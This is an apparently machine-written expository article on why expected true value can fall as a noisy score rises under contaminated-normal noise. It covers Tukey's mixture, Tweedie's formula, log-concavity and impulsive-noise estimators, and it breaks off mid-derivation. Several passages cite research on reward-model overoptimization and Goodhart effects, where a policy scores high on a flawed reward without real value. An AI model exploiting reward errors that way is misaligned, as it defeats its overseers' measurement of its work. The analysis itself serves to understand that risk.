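# When higher scores predict lower true value: selection under contaminated and mixture noise

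## Selecting on a noisy score, and noise that is mostly clean

Selection on a noisy score means choosing among candidates by an imperfect measure of what the chooser wants. Admissions officers do it with test results, investors with past returns, and medical funders with trial outcomes. The candidates at the top owe their places partly to luck, so on average they turn out worse than their scores suggested. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, the optimizer's curse or the winner's curse, among other names. In the textbook version the top scorer still has the highest expected true value, but this holds only for certain kinds of error. When most errors are small and a few are enormous, a candidate's expected true value can rise with its score up to a point and then fall.

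Neyman's *How much do you believe your results* starts with a research team that has run 2,000 randomised controlled trials, each of a different intervention. The true quality of the interventions has a standard deviation of 1, and each trial measures quality with an error that also has a standard deviation of 1, so the measured results have a variance of 2. Suppose, in addition to Neyman's opening case, that something went wrong in 20 of the trials, such as a slipped decimal point or staff recruiting the wrong patients. The errors in those trials are typically ten times as large as in the others, in either direction, and nobody knows which 20 they are.

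### Value, noise and score

The true value, V, is the quality the team wants. The team sees a score, X = V + N, where N is the error, or noise. The prior mean is the average true value before anyone looks at a score, and setting it to 0 only fixes the zero point of the scale.

The team needs the expected-value curve, m(x) = E[V | X = x], the average true value of the items that score exactly x. They can't get this curve from the scores alone because V is hidden, but they can calculate it from assumptions about how V and N vary.

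One of those assumptions is that V and N are independent, so knowing that an intervention is excellent tells us nothing about the error in its trial. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a mathematical post named after Goodhart's law (roughly, that measures become less trustworthy once people select on them), also models a score as the sum of value and independent error. A reader objected that real measures tend to fail in particular places. For example, smiling faces are good evidence of happy people, but not in a world filled with lifeless copies of faces. The reply was that independence is indeed a strong assumption, chosen to find out whether selection can go wrong even when error and value are unrelated. That seems the right reason to assume it, because misleading high scores are unsurprising if errors are largest where value is lowest, but need explaining if the errors are unrelated to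 value.

### When everything is normal

Suppose that V follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, and that N follows one with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. By Bayes's rule, the probability density of V among items scoring x is proportional to

exp(−v²/2τ²) × exp(−(x − v)²/2σ²).

The first factor favours values near the prior mean, the second values near the score. Collecting the terms in v gives another normal curve, with its centre at

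m(x) = x · τ²/(τ² + σ²).

This is a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true value, so it lies between 0 and 1. In Neyman's trials τ and σ are both 1 and the slope is one half, so the team should expect a quality of 2 from an intervention that scored 4, and 3 from one that scored 6. Noisier trials flatten the line. With σ = 3 the slope drops to a tenth, and a score of 6 predicts a quality of only 0.6. But if the noise is normal, the slope stays positive however large σ is. Under these assumptions, the intervention with the best measured performance also has the highest expected quality, which answers the question Neyman asks.

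Gao and colleagues (2022) use the same line for a different purpose in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They study reward models, which are programs trained to score a language model's outputs in place of a more trusted judge. They point out that if the reward model's score were true reward plus independent normal noise, true reward would rise whenever the score did. In their experiments it sometimes did not, and they concluded that either the noise had some other distribution or something besides noise was involved.

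The line does describe much ordinary selection. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions, scored the rewrites on a small set of test questions, and kept whichever did best. Under normal assumptions, the winner's true lead over the rest of its batch should be a fixed fraction of its apparent lead, which is the same shrinkage as in m(x). When they selected on 16 questions, the true lead, measured on other questions, was between 1% and 51% of the apparent lead, depending on the model and the task. The normal formula predicted this fraction with an average error of 0.064, and using the actual distribution of effects cut the error to 0.034. The formula overestimated the fraction in settings where a few rewrites had extreme effects, so the shape of the tails made some difference even here.

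### Light tails, heavy tails and a mixture

The important property of a distribution's tail, the part far from its centre, is how fast it shrinks. A light-tailed distribution has tails that shrink at least as fast as some exponential, meaning that the chance of an error larger than n stays below a constant times exp(−λn) for some positive λ. The normal distribution is well within this definition, since its tail falls roughly like exp(−n²/2) when the standard deviation is 1. The exponential distribution is the borderline case and still counts as light-tailed. A heavy-tailed distribution has tails that shrink more slowly than any exponential. The usual example is the Pareto distribution, often used to model wealth, in which the chance of exceeding n falls as a power of n, such as 1/n³.

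*Catastrophic Goodhart*, a paper on training language models with imperfect reward models, shows that when errors in the reward are light-tailed, the best policies reach arbitrarily high true value as the constraints are loosened. But heavy-tailed errors allow some policies to get arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the untrained starting point.

The contaminated normal sits awkwardly between the two. With probability 1 − ε an item gets its noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and with probability ε from a wider one with standard deviation kσ. Items of the first sort are clean and those of the second contaminated, and ε is the mixture weight. Writing φ(n; s) for the normal density with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the density of the noise is

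f(n) = (1 − ε) · φ(n; σ) + ε · φ(n; kσ).

Since the far tail is that of the wider normal, the mixture counts as light-tailed. Over the range of errors that people are likely to meet, it does not look it:

| Noise | Chance of an error above 5 | Of errors above 5, share above 10 | Of errors above 50, share above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0.00003% | practically none | practically none |
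| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.67% | 0.67% | practically none |
| Pareto, minimum 1, tail 1/n³ | 0.8% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Contaminated normal, σ = 1, k = 10, ε = 0.01 | 0.31% | 51% | practically none |

Among errors above 5, the contaminated normal produces more very large ones than the Pareto does. It behaves like the normal distribution it is made from only much further out.

### From Newcomb to Tukey

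Astronomers encountered this kind of error in the nineteenth century. Guttorp's *Newcomb, Simon* describes how Simon Newcomb examined 684 observations of transits of Mercury in 1882 and found more large errors than expected under a normal distribution, even after removing some of the extreme ones. Combining observations of different precision would produce this pattern. In 1886 Newcomb fitted a mixture of normals, all centred on zero, to the residuals, and used it to give discordant observations less weight instead of discarding them. Guttorp credits him with inventing the contaminated normal distribution.

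The American statistician John Tukey made this kind of mixture famous in a 1960 paper called "A survey of sampling from contaminated distributions". Kafadar (2003), in *John Tukey and Robustness*, quotes Tukey's account of how the work began. Years of contact with a colleague, Charles Winsor, had taught Tukey to beware of extreme observations, and above all of giving them high weight, as squaring does. Other statisticians disagreed, and Tukey wanted facts that might calm the argument. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, notes that Newcomb had arrived at such mixtures earlier. Huber credits Tukey's paper with recognizing for the first time that standard methods can be extremely sensitive to departures from normality too slight to notice.

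The paper's main example compares two measures of spread. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, and the mean deviation is the average distance from the mean. The astronomer Arthur Eddington and the statistician Ronald Fisher had earlier disagreed about which was better. Eddington found that the mean deviation worked better in practice, while Fisher showed that it is only 88% as efficient for strictly normal data. In a large sample, this means the standard deviation of 88 observations is as precise an estimate of spread as the mean deviation of 100. Tukey asked how this 88% changes when a small share of the data comes from a normal population with three times the standard deviation.

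The answer is that the advantage vanishes almost at once, though accounts differ on how soon. Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014), in *On the Efficiency of Gini's Mean Difference*, report that Tukey put the break-even share at 0.008. Kafadar gives Tukey's figure as 0.018 and adds a correction by Huber to 0.0018, which Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, also uses. The matter can be settled by arithmetic. RDocumentation's *meanAD*, a help page for the statistical language R, contains the formula for the efficiency of the mean deviation relative to the standard deviation in Tukey's mixture:

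R(ε) = ¼ · [3(1 + 80ε)/(1 + 8ε)² − 1] ÷ [π(1 + 8ε)/(2(1 + 2ε)²) − 1].

At ε = 0 this gives a relative efficiency of 0.876, which is Fisher's 88%. The relative efficiency reaches 1 at about ε = 0.00175, a value that Gerstenberger and Vogel also calculate and Huber rounds to 0.0018. At ε = 0.008, well past this break-even point, the mean deviation is already 35% more efficient than the standard deviation, and at ε = 0.05 it is about twice as efficient.

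The three brackets containing ε show why fewer than two observations in a thousand from the wide population are enough to overturn Fisher's ranking. An error from the wide population is on average three times as large as a clean one. Its square is nine times as large, and its fourth power 81 times. At the break-even share, the wide population raises the mean deviation by 0.35% and the variance by 1.4%, but it raises the average fourth power by 14%, and how much a standard deviation varies from one sample to the next depends on fourth powers.

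Tukey's example is about estimating spread rather than selection, but extreme observations have a large influence in both. Squaring deviations gives those observations extra weight, while picking the highest of 2,000 scores puts all the weight on one of them.

### Why contamination escapes notice

Hampel collected figures on gross errors from several fields and took 5–10% to be the rule. The figures included about 10% "wild shots" in engineering data, 8–12% gross errors in a spot check of a clinic's medical records, and 5% certain plus 2% suspected gross errors in seismogram readings. They date from the 1960s and early 1970s and vary a lot (one industrial data set of about 3,000 points seemed to contain no errors at all), but a share of 1% is modest by comparison.

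Such errors can still be hard to find. At Tukey's break-even share, a sample of 1,000 contains about two observations from the wide population. Each has a 68% chance of landing within three of the clean population's standard deviations from the centre, where it looks like an ordinary observation. Tukey called this danger "indetectable or barely detectable non-normality", a phrase Huber quotes.

Errors ten times as wide are easier to notice, but only in the tails. Of the noise in the table's contaminated normal, 67.7% lies within one clean standard deviation of zero, against 68.3% for a pure normal, so the middles of the two distributions look almost the same. But in 2,000 trials, about 12 errors would be larger than 5 in either direction, while a pure normal would produce none. Anyone who could see the errors would notice the problem immediately. The team in the example sees only scores,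 and a score of 7 might come from an exceptionally good intervention or a botched trial. The team can't tell which from the score alone unless it already knows how rare such interventions are.

The mixture is also a simplification, since real errors need not come in two kinds. Hampel cites Harold Jeffreys's analysis of nine long series of careful measurements, whose errors resembled t-distributions with 5 to 9 degrees of freedom. These distributions have power-law tails, like the Pareto. The contaminated normal is appealing because it needs only two parameters beyond σ, and both are easy to interpret as how often things go wrong and how badly.

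The standard example is the botched trials, with τ = 1, σ = 1, k = 10, ε = 0.01 and a prior mean of 0. Of the 2,000 interventions, about 1,980 have clean noise and about 20 have noise ten times as wide. The clean part contributes 0.99 to the noise variance and the contaminated part 1.00, so one item in a hundred accounts for about half of it. SAS's *The contaminated normal distribution* (2016) describes the same balance in an example from Tukey, where 10% of the noise is three times as wide.

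Suppose three of these trials have results of 4, 7 and 20. If all the noise were clean, the team would expect true qualities of 2, 3.5 and 10, and would choose the third. But about twenty of all the trials are bad, and the team doesn't know which. What true quality should it expect from each of these three, and should it still choose the one with the highest score?

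## Why expected true value rises and then falls

The team should expect a true quality of about 1.87 from the intervention that scored 4, 0.08 from the one that scored 7, and 0.20 from the one that scored 20, so it should choose the one with the lowest score. Each figure is an average of two predictions, one assuming the trial went wrong and one assuming it didn't, weighted by how likely each case is given the score.

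### Two lines and a changing weight

Suppose someone told the team which trials were bad. Among the clean trials V and N are both normal, so the expected true value lies on the straight line from the all-normal case, with slope

b1 = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Among the contaminated trials V has the same distribution as before, because a slipped decimal point is no likelier to strike a good intervention than a poor one. The noise is still normal but k times as wide, which gives another straight line through the origin, with slope

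b2 = τ²/(τ² + k²σ²).

In the standard example, b1 is 1/2 and b2 is 1/101, so a score of 6 predicts a quality of 3 if the trial was clean and about 0.06 if it was not.

Nobody has told the team anything, so it has to weight the two lines by the contamination probability c(x), the chance that a trial scoring x was a bad one:

m(x) = x · [(1 − c(x)) · b1 + c(x) · b2].

Bayes's rule supplies c(x). Clean scores are normal with variance s1² = τ² + σ², and contaminated scores are normal with variance s2² = τ² + k²σ². The odds that a trial is contaminated are the odds before anyone saw its score, multiplied by the ratio of the two densities at x:

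c/(1 − c) = [ε/(1 − ε)] · (s1/s2) · exp(δx²/2), where δ = 1/s1² − 1/s2².

With the standard numbers, s1² is 2, s2² is 101 and δ is 0.490, so the odds of contamination are 0.00142 · exp(0.245x²). The constant is small because only one trial in a hundred is bad, and because bad trials spread their scores over a range seven times as wide, so few of them land near 0. A score of 0 is therefore mild evidence that a trial went well, since it lowers the chance of contamination from 1% to 0.14%. The chance returns to 1% at a score of about 2.8, and the exponential term raises it quickly after that.

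| Score | Contamination probability | Expected value if clean | Expected value if contaminated | m(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.0 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.3% | 1.5 | 0.03 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 6.7% | 2.0 | 0.04 | 1.87 |
| 5 | 39% | 2.5 | 0.05 | 1.53 |
| 6 | 91% | 3.0 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| 7 | 99.6% | 3.5 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The row for 5 is easy to check by hand: 0.606 × 2.5 + 0.394 × 0.05 = 1.53.

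Near a score of 2, the team's 2,000 trials include about 205 clean trials and 0.8 contaminated ones per point of score. Near a score of 6, they include about 0.07 clean trials and 0.66 contaminated ones per point. Between those two scores, the density of clean trials drops by a factor of about 3,000, while that of contaminated trials drops by 15%. A score of 6 is routine for a contaminated trial, but a clean trial needs an excellent intervention, a lucky error, or some of both to reach it, and all of these are rare.

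As the score increases, both lines rise, which pushes m(x) up, but the weight shifts from the steep line to the shallow one, which pulls it down. At low scores the weight hardly changes, so m(x) follows the steep line. Between 4 and 6, the score grows by half, but the chance that the trial was clean falls from 93% to 9%, so m(x) drops sharply.

A score of 7 gives the team little information about the intervention because it is nearly always an error. Contaminated trials test interventions that are just as good, on average, as the others, so the team's estimate stays close to the prior mean. Both slopes are positive, so m(x) is above 0 for every positive score, and an intervention that scored 7 still has a slightly higher expected true value than an untested one. The curve eventually climbs again along the shallow line, which is why a score of 20 predicts a higher true value than a score of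 7.

A team that knew only the variances would miss this rise and fall. True value accounts for 1 of the 2.99 units of variance in the scores, so the best straight-line prediction has a slope of 0.33. The line gives a true value of 1.3 at a score of 4, which is too low, and 2.3 at a score of 7, which is far too high. Because a rising line ranks interventions in the same order as their scores, the team would still pick the intervention that scored 20.

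### Reading the curve off the density of scores

When V is normal there is a second route to m(x), which does not mention clean and contaminated items at all. Write h(x) for the density of the scores. Then

m(x) = −τ² · (the slope of log h at x).

The proof starts from the definition of a conditional average,

h(x) · m(x) = ∫ v · φ(v; τ) · f(x − v) dv,

where f is the density of the noise. The normal density has the special property that v · φ(v; τ) equals −τ² times its own derivative. Substituting this and integrating by parts moves the derivative onto f and leaves −τ² ∫ φ(v; τ) · f′(x − v) dv, which is −τ² · h′(x). Dividing both sides by h(x) gives the result. If the prior mean is not 0, it has to be added on the right.

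West (1982), in *Aspects of recursive Bayesian estimation*, gives this proof and credits it to a 1975 paper by Masreliez. Statisticians know the identity better as Tweedie's formula, which swaps the roles of the noise and the true value. *Tweedie's Formula and Score-Driven Updating* (2026) states that, for normal noise and a true value with any distribution, the expected true value is the observation plus the noise variance times the slope of the log density. Here the true value V is the normal part, so Tweedie's formula gives the expected noise, and subtracting that from the score gives the expected true value. Datta and Polson (2025), in *Polynomial Log-Marginals and Tweedie's Formula*, report that Jiaying Gu traced the formula back through Tukey to a 1926 paper by Dyson and suggested naming it after Eddington instead.

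The identity implies that m(x) rises where log h is concave, because the downward slope of log h gets steeper as the score rises, and falls where log h is convex, because the slope flattens. In the standard example, the log of the clean density is a steep parabola and the log of the contaminated density is a very shallow one. The log density of all scores follows the steep parabola until a little past 4, then bends to join the shallow one. This bend is convex, so expected value falls there. At a score of 4, the density is dropping at a rate that would divide it by 6.5 over the next point. At 7, the rate would divide it by only 1.09. The natural logarithms of these two factors, 1.87 and 0.08, are the values of m(x) in the table.

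This also means that the team needs to assume less than it seemed to. *Tweedie Calculus* (2026) explains, for the mirror-image case, that expected values depend only on the density of the observations, so one can calculate them without first recovering the hidden distribution. This helps a lot in theory, because with normal noise the error in an estimated slope can shrink as a power of the sample size, while the error in an estimate of the whole hidden distribution may shrink only with the logarithm of the sample size. A team that knew τ and assumed that V is normal could in principle plot its 2,000 scores and look for the bend, without a theory of what goes wrong in trials.

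In practice, 2,000 scores are too few to measure the curvature of the density between 4 and 7 or between −7 and −4, because only about seven scores would fall in each range. The data provide the least information about the scores that matter most for the choice, so the team has to rely on a model of its errors.

### Scores that leave the team less certain

*A General Derivative Identity for the Conditional Mean Estimator in Gaussian Noise* (2021) gives the rate at which expected true value changes as the observed score changes. In the simplest case, with normal noise, this rate is the variance of true value given the score, divided by the variance of the noise. Because a variance is never negative, expected true value cannot fall as the score rises when the noise is normal, whatever the distribution of true value.

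With a normal V and arbitrary noise the roles swap again. The expected noise changes at the rate Var(N | x)/τ². Once the score is fixed, N is just x − V, so the two have the same remaining variance, and the expected true value changes at the rate

m′(x) = 1 − Var(V | x)/τ².

So the curve falls exactly where seeing the score leaves the team less certain about an intervention's quality than it was before the trial. Data reduce uncertainty on average, but a particular score can increase it. In the standard example, the variance of V is 1 before the trial. A score of 2 lowers it to 0.51 and a score of 4 to 0.77, but a score of 5 raises it to 2.13, because that score could plausibly come from either a clean trial of an intervention worth about 2.5 or a botched trial of one worth about 0. The slope at that point is −1.13, so expected quality falls faster than the score rises. The variance is 1.68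 at a score of 6 and 1.04 at 7, where the team has mostly concluded that the trial failed.

West describes the same three zones for contaminated normal noise. Small observations effectively belong to the narrow component and large ones to the wide component, but intermediate ones are difficult because they could belong to either. West calls the increase in variance "quite natural".

West studied how to update forecasts when some measurements are outliers, and the method is meant to produce this fall. West defines a robust analysis as one where an observation's influence on the estimate peaks and then decays as the observation gets more extreme. Someone who calculates m(x) and acts on it has already accounted for the fall. Ranking by the score itself causes errors because the score keeps rising after the expected true value starts to fall.

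### Why log-concave noise rules out a fall

Under contaminated normal noise, expected true value rises and then falls as the score increases, even though the noise has light tails. The relevant property is log-concavity, not the heavy tails usually blamed when selection goes wrong. A density is log-concave if its logarithm is concave, which means that its proportional rate of decline never decreases as you move outward from the peak.

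To see why this is the right condition, compare two possible qualities, 1 and 2, in the standard example. A trial that scored 4 must have had an error of 3 if the quality is 1, or 2 if the quality is 2. Errors of 3 are about 11 times rarer than errors of 2, so a quality of 2 is about 11 times as likely to produce this score. For a trial that scored 6, the errors would be 5 and 4. An error of 5 almost certainly comes from a botched trial, and an error of 4 does about three times in four. Botched trials spread their errors so widely that an error of 5 is only 1.4 times rarer than an error of 4, so a score of 6 is weaker evidence of the higher quality than a score of 4. If every intervention had a quality of either 1 or 2, with equal chances, the expected quality would be 1.92 given a score of 4 and only 1.59 given a score of 6.

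Saumard and Wellner (2014), in *Log-Concavity and Strong Log-Concavity*, show that a noise density is log-concave if and only if, for every pair of true values, a higher score favours the larger value at least as strongly as a lower score does. With log-concave noise, raising the score therefore never shifts belief towards lower true values, so m(x) cannot fall, whatever the distribution of V. If the noise is not log-concave, the evidence for the larger value weakens over some range of rising scores for at least one pair of values. In a population containing only those two values, m(x) would fall over that range.

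Saumard and Wellner also give a calculus version. Let r(n) = −f′(n)/f(n) be the proportional rate at which the noise density falls at n. Then

m′(x) = −Cov(V, r(N) | X = x).

Among items with the same score, those with higher true values must have lower errors. If r increases with n, as it does for log-concave noise, items with higher V have lower r, so the covariance is negative or zero and m(x) does not fall. (Their proposition also assumes that V is log-concave, but this step uses only the assumption about the noise.) For a normal density, r(n) is n/σ², which keeps increasing with n. In the contaminated normal, r reaches about 2.8 at an error of 3.1, then drops to 0.07 at an error of 5, which allows the covariance to become positive.

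Normal, uniform, logistic and double exponential densities are all log-concave. The double exponential, which is the exponential distribution reflected about zero, is a borderline case because its log density is straight on each side. West points out that with this noise the expected true value rises towards a constant. If τ is 1 and the average size of an error is also 1, that constant is 1, so the team would never expect more than one standard deviation of quality, however high the result.

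All log-concave densities have light tails, but many light-tailed densities, including the contaminated normal, are not log-concave. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that sufficiently free optimisation reaches high true value when errors are light-tailed. However, light tails do not guarantee that every increase in score along the way raises expected true value.

When the noise is not log-concave, expected true value can fall as the score rises, but it doesn't have to. The Cauchy distribution is far from log-concave, with tails so heavy that it has no mean. Yet West shows that if V and N are both Cauchy, the expected true value is a straight line in the score, just as in the normal case. Enormous errors are common there, but so are enormous true values, and a huge score is no stronger evidence of one than of the other. The fall in the standard example requires both a true value that is almost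 never extreme and an error that occasionally is.

### The same curve in telecommunications

Engineers have met this curve when recovering signals from telephone and power lines, where most interference is mild but some comes in strong bursts. The signal is often the sum of many small transmissions, which makes it close to normal. *Bayesian Estimation of a Gaussian source in Middleton's Class-A Impulsive Noise* (Banelli, 2011) derives m(x) as the estimate of the signal with the smallest mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between estimate and truth.

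Middleton's Class A model is a contaminated normal with infinitely many components. At any moment, some number j of burst sources are active. This number follows a Poisson distribution with mean A, so the chance of j sources is βⱼ = exp(−A) · Aʲ/j!. The noise is then normal with variance σⱼ², which consists of a fixed background plus an equal contribution from each active source. The total power of the bursts does not depend on A, so a small A means that bursts are rare and huge. In the notation used here, Banelli's formula is

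m(x) = x · Σ wⱼ(x) · τ²/(τ² + σⱼ²),

where the weights wⱼ(x) add up to 1 and are proportional to

[βⱼ/√(τ² + σⱼ²)] · exp[−x²/(2(τ² + σⱼ²))].

The expected true value at a given score is a weighted average of straight lines, one for each noise component. Each line's weight is the probability, given the score, that its component produced the noise. This formula works for any mixture of zero-centred normals. The standard example has two components, with standard deviations of 1 and 10 and mixing proportions of 0.99 and 0.01.

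Banelli plots the estimate for values of A from 0.001 to 10, with noise of total power 1 split equally between background and bursts. When A is large, many sources overlap, the noise is nearly normal, and the curve is close to a straight line. Banelli describes the curve as roughly "limiting" large observations at A = 0.1 and "blanking" them at A = 0.001. At A = 0.1, bursts are present about a tenth of the time, and a single one makes the noise 3.3 times as wide as the background. For a signal that also has power 1, the formula then gives an estimate that stays within a fairly narrow range, reaching 1.5 at an observation of 3, dipping to 0.8 near 5, and rising to only 1.2 at 10. At A = 0.001, bursts are present a thousandth of the time and make the noise 32 times as wide. For the same signal, the estimate is 2.7 at an observation of 5 and 0.02 at 7. When bursts are rarer and larger, the estimate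 falls later but much more steeply, because an observation too large for ordinary noise can plausibly be explained only by a burst, which makes it nearly useless for estimating the signal.

These two shapes suggest two simpler rules that cheap hardware can apply. A soft limiter leaves an observation unchanged up to a threshold α and reports α for anything higher. A blanker also leaves observations unchanged up to a threshold, but reports 0 above it. Both treat negative observations symmetrically. Banelli derives an equation for the best threshold for each rule.

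For the limiter, α should equal the average true value of all items that score above α, because they all get the same estimate and the best single estimate for a group is its average. For the blanker, α should be the score at which m(α) = α/2. The expected true value at that score is halfway between the two possible estimates, α and 0, so both have the same expected squared error.

In simulations with a billion observations for each setting, Banelli found that in almost every case at least one of the two rules did nearly as well as the full formula. Both rules do worse in the standard example, because neither shrinks ordinary scores and there even a clean score needs halving. The best limiter has a threshold of only 0.84. The best blanker discards everything and has no positive threshold, because m(x) is below x/2 at every positive score. Banelli could not prove that a positive threshold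 always exists and argued that one should, since a blanker that never helps would make no sense. However, a blanker can fail to help at any threshold when the clean noise is as large as the signal.

The remedy is to halve the scores before limiting or blanking them. The table gives the mean squared error of several rules in the standard example.

| Estimate of true value | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
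| Always 0 | 1.00 |
| Half the score | 0.75 |
| Best straight line, slope 0.33 | 0.67 |
| The score, limited to 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Half the score, limited to 1.45 | 0.53 |
| Half the score up to 5.2, and 0 beyond | 0.515 |
| m(x) | 0.513 |

Halving the scores and discarding any above 5.2 is almost as accurate as using the exact curve. This cutoff is very close to the score above which a trial is more likely to be contaminated than clean.

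But a rule can estimate well on average and still lead to bad choices. Given one trial that scored 4 and another that scored 5.1, the halving rule estimates their qualities at 2 and 2.55, and so favors the second. The exact expected qualities are 1.87 and 1.41, so the first is the better choice. Few trials score between 4 and 5.2, so the mistake adds little to the mean squared error, but those are the trials a team will look at when it wants its best intervention.

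## Where the peak falls and how it depends on the share of contaminated noise

In the standard example, expected true value reaches its maximum of 1.90 at a score of 4.29. The curve turns down there even though a trial with that score still has an 89% chance of having gone well. If bad trials were ten times rarer, the peak would move only to 5.12. Setting the slope of m(x) to zero gives both peak locations. Except where a source is named, the derivations and figures in this section are new calculations from the formulas for m(x) and c(x).

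### The balance at the peak

As the score rises, the contamination probability grows at the rate c(1 − c)δx. The slope of the curve is therefore

m′(x) = (1 − c)·b1 + c·b2 − c(1 − c)·(b1 − b2)·δx².

The first two terms are the gain along the two lines, and the last is the loss from the changing weight. In the standard example b2 is only 1/101. Setting it to zero leaves b1·(1 − c)·(1 − c·δx²), which changes sign when

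c(x) = 1/(δx²).

If a trial's score rises by 1%, its expected quality given that it was clean also rises by 1%, but the odds that it was contaminated rise by δx² per cent, which is about 9% near a score of 4.3. When the chance of contamination is c, a 9% rise in the odds lowers the chance that the trial was clean by 9c per cent. At low scores c is tiny, so the gain in expected quality is larger than this loss. The two effects cancel when 9c reaches 1, at a contamination probability of about 11%.

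To find the score at which this happens, write u for δx². If c is 1/u, the odds of contamination are 1/(u − 1), and putting those odds into the formula for c(x) gives the peak equation:

u/2 + ln(u − 1) = ln[((1 − ε)/ε) · (s2/s1)].

In the standard example, the right-hand side is 6.56, so u is 8.96 and the peak is at x = 4.28. Keeping b2 in the calculation moves the peak to 4.29.

Particle physicists have solved the same equation. Frühwirth and Waltenberger (2010), in *Redescending M-estimators and Deterministic Annealing*, wanted to locate the point where particles emerge from a collision, using measured tracks of which some are badly wrong. They weight each observation by the probability that it is sound, treating the density of bad observations as flat, which corresponds to letting s2 grow very large here. They then ask which observation has the most influence on the estimate. Their answer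 uses the Lambert W-function, which recovers w from the product w·exp(w). If L stands for the right-hand side of the peak equation, their formula becomes

u = 1 + 2·W(½ · exp(L − ½)).

In their setting, an observation has its greatest influence at 2.0 standard deviations and is as likely to be bad as good at 2.5. In the standard example, which is on a different scale, the peak also comes first, at a score of 4.29, and a trial becomes more likely bad than good at 5.17.

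The table gives the peak for four mixture weights, with τ = σ = 1 and k = 10. The exact column keeps b2.

| ε | Peak, exact | Peak, from the equation | Contamination probability at the peak | m(x) at the peak | m(5) | m(6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 3.31 | 19% | 1.35 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 4.29 | 4.28 | 11% | 1.90 | 1.53 | 0.34 |
| 0.001 | 5.12 | 5.11 | 8% | 2.36 | 2.35 | 1.56 |
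| 0.0001 | 5.87 | 5.86 | 6% | 2.76 | 2.48 | 2.74 |

Each tenfold drop in ε moves the peak by less than one unit, and each move is a little smaller than the last. This is because the density of clean scores falls quickly, by a factor of about seven between 4.3 and 5.1. So if bad trials become ten times rarer, they make up the same share of trials at a slightly higher score than before.

For very small ε, the term u/2 dominates the left-hand side and ln(1/ε) dominates the right. If k is also large, δ is close to 1/s1², and the peak is roughly at

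x ≈ s1 · √(2 ln(1/ε)).

This gives 3.03, 4.29, 5.26 and 6.07 for the four rows. The match at ε = 0.01 is luck, because the terms left out happen to cancel there, but the formula shows the growth correctly. To double the distance from zero to the peak, contamination must become rare enough to raise ε to the fourth power, for instance from one in ten to one in ten thousand. (In the exact figures, where the omitted terms still matter, that change takes the peak from 3.32 to 5.87, somewhat less than double.)

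### What a wrong guess at ε costs

Because the peak moves slowly, a rough guess at ε locates it fairly well. If the team thinks 0.5% or 2% of its trials went wrong when the true share is 1%, it will put the peak at about 4.55 or 4.01. An intervention at either score has a true expected quality within 0.05 of the maximum.

Larger errors in estimating ε lose more expected quality, and underestimating contamination is worse than overestimating it. A team that believed ε was 0.1 would aim for a score of 3.32, where the true expected quality is 1.63, a loss of 0.28. If it believed ε was 0.001, it would aim for 5.12, where the true expected quality is 1.39, a loss of 0.52. Because the curve rises gently before the peak and falls steeply after it, a team unsure about ε does better to assume somewhat more contamination than its best guess.

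The height of the curve just past the peak depends strongly on ε, the share of contaminated noise. At a score of 6, expected quality is 2.74 if one trial in ten thousand is contaminated and 0.09 if one in ten is. At a score of 5, halving ε from 1% changes expected quality, m(5), to 1.90, and doubling it changes m(5) to 1.11. The odds of contamination at that score are close to even and proportional to ε/(1 − ε), so any error in the share directly affects the estimate.

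This matters whenever the team must choose between particular trials. With ε = 0.01, a trial that scored 4 is a better choice than one that scored 5.1, but if ε is below about 0.0038, the trial that scored 5.1 is better. So a team that knows only that between 0.1% and 1% of its trials went wrong can locate the peak to within a point, but it can't tell which of these two trials to choose.

### Wider errors and better measurement

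How far out the peak lies depends on the distribution of scores alone. This follows from the identity that makes m(x) equal to −τ² times the slope of the log density: τ² multiplies the whole curve and cannot move its maximum. For a contaminated normal, two numbers are enough to fix the peak's position in units of s1, the standard deviation of clean scores. One is ε and the other is the ratio of the two score variances,

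R = s2²/s1² = (τ² + k²σ²)/(τ² + σ²).

The peak's position depends on k and τ/σ only through R and s1. The table gives this position for ε = 0.01, along with the largest share of contamination at which the curve still has a peak.

| True value and clean noise | k | R | Peak when ε = 0.01, in units of s1 | Largest ε with a peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = σ | 1.5 | 1.6 | 4.84 | 0.032 |
| τ = σ | 2 | 2.5 | 3.61 | 0.30 |
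| τ = σ | 3 | 5 | 3.09 | 0.74 |
| τ = σ | 10 | 50.5 | 3.03 | 0.994 |
| τ = σ | 100 | 5,000 | 3.57 | above 0.9999 |
| τ² = 10σ² | 3 | 1.7 | 4.53 | 0.054 |
| τ² = 10σ² | 10 | 10 | 2.96 | 0.92 |

As k grows from 1.5, the peak first moves towards zero and then away from it. With τ = σ, it is closest to zero at a k of about 5. When bad errors are only slightly wider than clean ones, the two kinds of trial have similar scores, so only a very high score clearly indicates an error. When bad errors are enormous, they spread the scores so widely that few fall near the peak. The density of bad scores in that region is roughly proportional to ε/k, so making the errors ten times larger has about the same effect as making them ten times rarer. With k = 100 and ε = 0.01, the peak is at a score of 5.06, compared with 5.12 for k = 10 and ε = 0.001.

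Better measurement changes the height of the peak more than its position. With k = 10 and ε = 0.01, raising τ² from σ² to 10σ² leaves the peak about three clean standard deviations above the mean. But its height rises from 1.9 to 2.5 standard deviations of true value, because a clean score predicts true value much more accurately.

### When the curve never falls

Dividing the slope by τ² and using b1 = τ²/s1² and b2 = τ²/s2² shows that m(x) falls at a score x only if

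c(1 − c)δ²x² > (1 − c)/s1² + c/s2².

If this fails at every score, the curve has no peak. Checking every score sounds laborious, but the condition simplifies. Let o be the odds of contamination at x, and let a be the odds at a score of 0, which equal ε/((1 − ε)√R). Then δx² is 2 ln(o/a), and the inequality becomes

ln(1/a) > (R/o + R + 1 + o)/(2(R − 1)) − ln o.

Only the left-hand side depends on ε. The right-hand side is very large both when o is near zero and when it is very large, and in between it has a single lowest point, at

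o = (R − 1) + √(R² − R + 1).

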